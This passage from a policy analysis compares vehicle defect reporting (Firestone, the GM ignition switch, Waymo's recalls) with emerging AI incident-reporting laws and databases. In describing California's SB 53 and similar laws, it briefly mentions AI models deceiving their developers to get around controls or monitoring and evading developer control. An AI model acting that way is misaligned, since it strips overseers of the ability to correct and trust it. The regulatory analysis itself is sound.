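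Senior NHTSA staff also preferred investigations that were likely to end in a recall, and about 70% of the investigations in 2011 and 2012 did. A rate that high may mean NHTSA was passing over too many uncertain cases. In 2013 it declined 32 of 56 proposed investigations of cars and other light vehicles, and it recorded no reason for 18 of the 32.

### Ford and Firestone

Congress passed the TREAD Act after treads peeled off Firestone tyres at speed, often on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. Several groups had noticed the pattern before the public did. In 1996 some personal injury lawyers and a consultant knew of a series of failures but didn't tell NHTSA. They feared that if NHTSA investigated and found no defect, their clients' cases would suffer.

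In July 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, found 21 claims involving tread failure on Firestone tyres, 14 of them on Ford Explorers, and emailed NHTSA about them. He later sent about 30 more. NHTSA's staff thought these were too few to act on because tens of millions of the tyres were on the road. State Farm could see the pattern because it insured about a fifth of American cars, but it could not make anyone respond.

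Firestone had many more claims than State Farm, but Firestone executives told Congress that the company had not traditionally used claims to judge how its tyres performed. Ford lacked those claims because tyre makers, not carmakers, provide the warranty on tyres. Ford did know of failures abroad and began replacing tyres in Saudi Arabia in 1999, but no law required it to tell NHTSA.

KHOU, a Houston television station, reported on the crashes involving Firestone tyres in February 2000. NHTSA opened an investigation in May, and in August Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres, of which about 6.5 million were still in use. NHTSA eventually received reports of 271 deaths. If every death involved a recalled tyre, that is about one death per 53,000 recalled tyres.

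Safety campaigners estimated that a nylon layer to help hold the tread on would have cost about a dollar a tyre. In 2001 Ford replaced another 13 million tyres at a cost of $2.1 billion after tax. Yet neither company had seen any warning in its sales. Ford sold about 429,000 Explorers in 1999 and a record 445,000 in 2000, and Firestone's sales halved only after the recall.

The TREAD Act addressed several of these failures by requiring manufacturers to report claims and foreign recalls, so NHTSA no longer depended on an insurer to volunteer information about claims.

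### The GM ignition switch

Even with the new reports, NHTSA missed a defect in General Motors (GM) cars for a decade. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several similar cars turned too easily. If a driver's knee knocked the key, the engine could stop, and the airbags might then fail to inflate in a crash. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* reports at least 124 deaths from the defect.

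| Date | GM | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | An engineer approved the switch although it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed | A Saturn Ion driver complained that the engine had cut out three times; contractors filed this partly under headlights |
| 2005–06 | Engineers considered a better switch and managers rejected it; GM later fitted one to new cars under the old part number | GM sent an employee's account of the fault, filed under engine cooling; a customer sent a letter that identified the cause |
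| 2007 | GM passed on a state trooper's report that linked the switch to airbags that failed in a fatal crash | Two employees read the report without noting the link; a panel declined to investigate the airbags |
| 2010–13 | GM investigated the airbags but did not find the cause until an engineer working for a victim's family compared old and new switches | A screener reconsidered the case and dropped it because complaints were falling |
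| 2014 | GM began the recall | |

In a letter of June 2005, the customer called the fault "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one". But GM's engineers treated a stalled engine as an inconvenience, because the driver could still steer and brake, and they didn't realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags. GM quietly improved the switch but kept the old part number, which made it harder to see why older cars had more airbag failures than newer ones.

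NHTSA made a similar mistake. In 2007 a screener linked the airbag failures to four deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes. But an investigator found that the Cobalt and Ion had about the same rate of airbag complaints as comparable cars, and other staff thought the airbags hadn't deployed because the occupants weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. The rate combined every kind of airbag complaint, so it could look normal even if one cause was found only in these cars. The panel asked for further monitoring, but the screener responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over. According to the Office of Inspector General, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models before the recall, though many had nothing to do with the switch.

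The better switch would have cost about 90 cents more per car in 2005, plus $400,000 for tooling, and saved 10 to 15 cents in warranty repairs. For the 2.6 million cars that GM first recalled over the defective switch, the added cost would have been less than $3 million. If preventing a death is worth $9 million, roughly the figure that the Department of Transportation used in 2014, then preventing 124 deaths would have been worth $1.1 billion, or more than $400 per car. GM's calculation counted only the warranty savings, which implies an α of about 0.0003. The people who made it left out the deaths because they didn't know that anyone would die.

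GM later paid victims about $595 million through a compensation fund and forfeited $900 million to settle a criminal case, so in hindsight its α was around 1 or higher. But GM began paying nine years after the decision, and might never have paid if one family hadn't hired an engineer.

Customers could not realistically have discovered the danger themselves. If the 2.6 million cars averaged 70,000 miles each before the recall, the switch killed one person per 1.5 billion miles. Crashes of all kinds on American roads kill about 16 people over the same distance. GM sold roughly 200,000 Cobalts a year from 2005 to 2007. Even in 2014, the year of the recall, GM's total US sales rose by about 5%.

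### How many miles prove a car safe

Driverless cars' sensors record each crash, which makes it much easier to tell what went wrong, but it is still difficult to prove that the cars rarely kill people. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how many miles of driving that would take. American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, which the same cars would need 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

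Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven about that far while carrying paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At the pace it had earlier reported, over 4 million miles a week, it should have passed 275 million in early July.

That total doesn't meet the test, because 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's car was hardly to blame, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes deaths for which the other driver was responsible. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths alone.

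The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. The estimated reduction was 82% for crashes causing any injury, 93% for those injuring pedestrians, and 48% for injuries in rear-end crashes.

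Waymo did this analysis itself, but it published the data and used methods from peer-reviewed papers. Its comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its main cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars keep to urban roads Waymo has mapped. These results don't show how the cars would perform elsewhere, but a difference of 58 to 3 is far too large to be luck.

The total also combines many versions of the software. A version that drove 4 million miles a week for two months would cover about 35 million miles. Showing that its death rate was low would take eight times that distance, even if nobody died. Waymo relies on simulation and other checks to judge each new version.

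### What companies must report

Since June 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or certain driver-assistance systems were on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. Companies originally had to report the most serious crashes within one day and update the report within ten. They reported less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly. Cruise's $1.5 million settlement was for failing to fully report its 2023 crash under this order.

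NHTSA made smaller amendments in August 2021 and April 2023. A third, in force since June 2025, reduced the burden on companies. They now have five days to report a serious crash, and they don't have to report a minor crash unless it probably caused more than $1,000 of property damage. They also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car was towed. According to Waymo, the amendment also removed zip codes from the form, but NHTSA restored them that September.

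The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. The order also misses dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, and such driving led to most of Waymo's recent recalls.

### Waymo's recalls

| Recall filed | Fault | Vehicles | Known events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | New software |
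| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus still had its stop signals out | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | New software |
| May 2026 | Slowed but didn't stop for floods on faster roads | 3,791 | One empty car entered a flood | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| July 2026 | Drove into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13 entries | New software and driving limits |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | Drove in closed freeway lanes; failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | At least 11 lane entries; one collision at a junction | Software for hand signals; still working on closed lanes |

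Waymo can act quickly once it recognises a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted driving near likely floods the day one car entered deep water, and decided on a recall four days later. Waymo took much longer to address collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists collisions from December 2022, and the last car received its new software in December 2024.

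The school bus fault began in August 2025, when Waymo updated how its software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says Waymo's monitoring found the first case on 22 September, and every car had a fix by 17 November.

That fix may not have been enough. Using cameras on its buses, the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars by late 2025, including some after Waymo had updated its software. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had worked. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy.

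The freeway fault also returned. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), every driverless car had new software for construction zones by 29 June. But Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that at least eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and three more cars drove into closed lanes a few days later. At the earlier rate of eight entries in 37 days, Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an entry to be 95% confident that the update had helped at all.

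California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. It had reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). So a regulator can make a company lose business over a dangerous fault before the fault hurts anyone or drives customers away.

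### What a software recall costs

GM had to ship parts to dealers and persuade owners to bring in their cars, and many owners never respond to a recall. Waymo owns its cars and installed the school bus fix across the fleet in 12 days. The main costs of a software fix are finding the cause, writing the code and testing it, and these don't grow much with the number of cars.

This can make a rare fault worth fixing even when α is low. Suppose a fault in 2.6 million cars will do $1 billion of harm if nobody fixes it. At $100 per car, a mechanical repair costs $260 million, so a manufacturer will willingly pay for it only if α is above 0.26. If a software fix costs $2 million in total, α only has to be above 0.002.

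Cheap repairs also give a company less reason to look for faults before release, and people may be harmed before a fix arrives. An update can introduce a new fault in every vehicle within weeks, as the August 2025 update did.

AI developers can replace a model at least as fast if they run it on their own computers. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. But a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Some business customers also keep using an old version because a new one might break their software.

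Harmful AI answers may also be harder to fix than vehicle defects. Waymo traced the school bus fault to a particular change in its predictions. AI developers often can't trace a harmful answer to a specific cause like this, and training the model to avoid that answer may change its behaviour elsewhere. A filter is easier to add but may miss the same question worded differently, as happened when Google removed some of its misleading summaries about liver tests.

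Cheap updates also don't help anyone discover a fault. Waymo's cars drive in public, where police officers, passengers and school bus cameras can catch their mistakes. By contrast, when a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice in a private conversation, usually nobody else sees it.

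## What reporting of AI failures exists so far

American carmakers must tell regulators about every claim that one of their vehicles killed or injured someone. No AI developer in the United States has a duty that broad. Three states have passed reporting laws, but they cover little besides disasters. The European Union's AI Act defines reportable incidents more broadly and contains two reporting duties, one of which the EU has delayed.

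| Duty | Applies from | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
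| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days |

None of these laws requires a developer to report how many times people used its model, so a regulator could not calculate a failure rate from the reports.

### State laws aimed at disasters

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

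1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

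A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident. It must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. (The crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft.)

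The other two states copied these definitions almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

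In the running example, 1,000 failures a day do $10,000 of harm each, so the total reaches $1 billion in 100 days. If one failure in 100 also seriously injured somebody, more than 50 people would be hurt within six days. The developer would still have no catastrophe to report, because no single incident comes near either threshold. Lawyers could argue that all the failures caused by one faulty update are a single incident, but the developer would still not have to report a catastrophe, because giving a wrong dose of medicine isn't on the list of dangerous conduct.

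Loss of control has no minimum size, so one injury is enough. If the clinic's agent cancelled an urgent scan and the patient died, the family might argue that the clinic had lost control of the agent. That would be much harder to argue about a chatbot that gave a parent a wrong answer. None of the three laws defines "loss of control", and a developer has good reason to read the term narrowly.

Even a developer that reports an incident has to provide very little information. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. California's form requires the same information. The public can't see the reports, though each state will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting with California in 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents,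 but the agencies don't have to review these reports.

New York's first version of the law went a little further. Its text, as published on Counsel Stack, covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this was demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Small failures could therefore count, but only if they showed that a large one had become more likely. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. She signed a version closer to California's in March 2026.

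There is a reasonable case for this narrow focus. A regulator can see that an event with 50 deaths matters without knowing how many people use the model, and companies can't pay for the worst catastrophes afterwards. But the California Legislature also wrote that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor what AI does after release, and its definitions leave out most of that activity.

### Audits and other counts

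From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see whatever material is reasonably necessary, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with some redactions, within 30 days.

These audits check whether a developer has followed the disclosure rules and its own safety framework, which by definition concerns catastrophic risk. They could reveal a lot about how developers handle disasters, but an auditor could approve everything without finding out how often the company's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose.

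Another California law comes closer to counting everyday harm. As passed in 2025, SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. This count includes the times the safeguard worked but leaves out the times it failed. If referrals doubled, the chatbot might have become better at recognising a crisis, or it might have twice as many users.

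The New York and California laws may also change. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that they could be prime targets for a federal challenge, because a presidential order directs agencies to contest state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

### The European rules

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is an AI system malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights also count. An incident can qualify with only one victim, so scattered failures can each count as serious incidents.

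The most important duty for chatbots is in Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, adds deadlines, such as ten days for reporting a death. Under the code, reports should also include any related patterns the developer has noticed, including aggregate data on near misses. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to revealing an accumulation of small harms.

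Suppose one failure in 1,000 in the running example kills or seriously injures someone, or 365 cases a year. If the developer learned of 6% of them, the typical reporting rate for drug reactions, it would send the AI Office about 22 reports. An official who read them together might well spot a pattern. But the developer's logs usually end with the conversation, so it would learn of a case only if somebody complained, sued or talked to a journalist. The other failures would go unnoticed, as would most losses of money.

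Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or act as safety components in medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk just because someone asks it about medicine. Reporting deadlines depend on the severity and type of incident (Jones Walker, 2025). A developer has two days to report a "widespread infringement", which involves a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. This could include many small harms, but only if the developer has broken the law.

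These rules were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, lists incident reporting among the delayed rules. The European Commission had published draft guidance on how to report incidents and opened a consultation on it (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the delay.

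Systems already on sale when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Soares (2026) warns in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some of the most sensitive systems could stay outside the rules permanently. Products built on language models are less likely to stay exempt because developers replace the models so often, but that depends on whether a new model counts as a significant change. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

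Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after sale. The Commission had the power to impose a standard monitoring plan, which could have included the number of uses. The July amendment removed that power and instead required the Commission to publish a voluntary template by September 2027.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers a broader range of harms. Search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks such as those to public health and children, and pay for yearly audits. The July amendment makes these assessments the starting point for judging AI built into such services, such as AI Overviews in Google Search. The companies also publish how many people use their services, which partly substitutes for the number of uses, but they don't have to publish a failure rate.

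### What incident databases count

The public AI Incident Database has collected reports since 2020. People send in reports, most of them news stories, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, and the model in the running example would fail that many times in under six hours.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in the news. Software can read far more stories than volunteers can, but it can't find a failure that no journalist covered. Both collections therefore contain many newsworthy failures and few ordinary errors, such as wrong tax thresholds.

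The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. A database could have one entry for Grok generating millions of sexualised images and one for Air Canada's chatbot misleading a single customer about a discount.

The yearly totals also cannot show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The 2024 total was 56% higher than the 2023 total, but ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between November 2023 and December 2024. If use of other systems grew as fast, reported incidents per user fell. The total may also have risen because journalists became more interested in AI.

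The databases are much better at showing that a kind of failure exists. A hospital considering a transcription system can learn from a single well-documented case that other systems have produced text that nobody said, and can then test for it.

### What developers publish

Only developers publish anything like a failure rate. OpenAI has estimated how often its models produce some kinds of disallowed content, and Anthropic has estimated how often conversations with Claude could seriously distort a user's view of reality. These figures are more informative than a list of news stories because they measure failures against a total number of conversations.

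Almost all existing reports of AI failures concern failures much more common than one in a million. OpenAI's simulation method could not measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000. The main exception is Google's 2024 figure for prohibited content in AI Overviews, which was fewer than one in 7 million unique queries.

These reporting laws don't require developers to publish such figures again or to agree on what to count. SB 53 requires a public report with each new model, but the report mostly covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but this wouldn't cover a misleading claim about medical answers.

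In December 2026, an outsider would probably learn of a one-in-a-million failure from a journalist or a lawsuit, and could not reliably tell how common it was. Only a very large customer could estimate the rate from its own records.

### Would wider reporting work?

A law could require developers to report how many serious failures of each kind they found, and in how many uses. Regulators could then see whether a new model was worse than the last one, and a careful developer could show buyers more convincing evidence than its own assurances.

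The cost looks manageable for large companies. Checking the sample of 30 million uses in the earlier example would cost $3 million, which is 0.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws. For a start-up with $10 million in revenue it would be 30%, so a law would need to exempt small developers or let them check fewer uses.

Critics also worry that regulators would receive more trivial reports than they could handle. If the developer in the running example reported every failure separately, it would send 365,000 reports a year, nearly five times the number of complaints that America's vehicle safety regulator received in 2014. This objection is strong against separate reports on minor failures but much weaker against totals, which carmakers already file every quarter. Regulators would still need details of the worst cases, since totals don't show what went wrong.

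Privacy is harder to protect. A total reveals nothing about any one user, but a person or program must read conversations to produce it, and people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. Some business customers pay for services in which the developer keeps no record of their conversations. Applying a reporting rule to these services would force developers to keep data they now delete, while exempting them would leave failures like those of the bank's chatbot unreported.

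The most serious objection is that developers might stop looking for failures they would have to report. Suppose a model has a serious fault. Finding it costs $3 million, and once the developer reports it, repairs and lawsuits cost another $50 million. If the developer doesn't look, the fault still has a 10% chance of coming out and costing the same $50 million. Looking costs $53 million and not looking costs $5 million on average, so a selfish developer won't look. State fines for failing to report are at most $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states, far less than the $48 million difference.

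A law could get around this by requiring every large developer to check a random sample of a fixed size each year, so that ignorance would no longer be an excuse. Someone independent would have to confirm that the sample was random and the graders weren't too lenient. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could do this, but only if the state extended their work beyond catastrophic risk.
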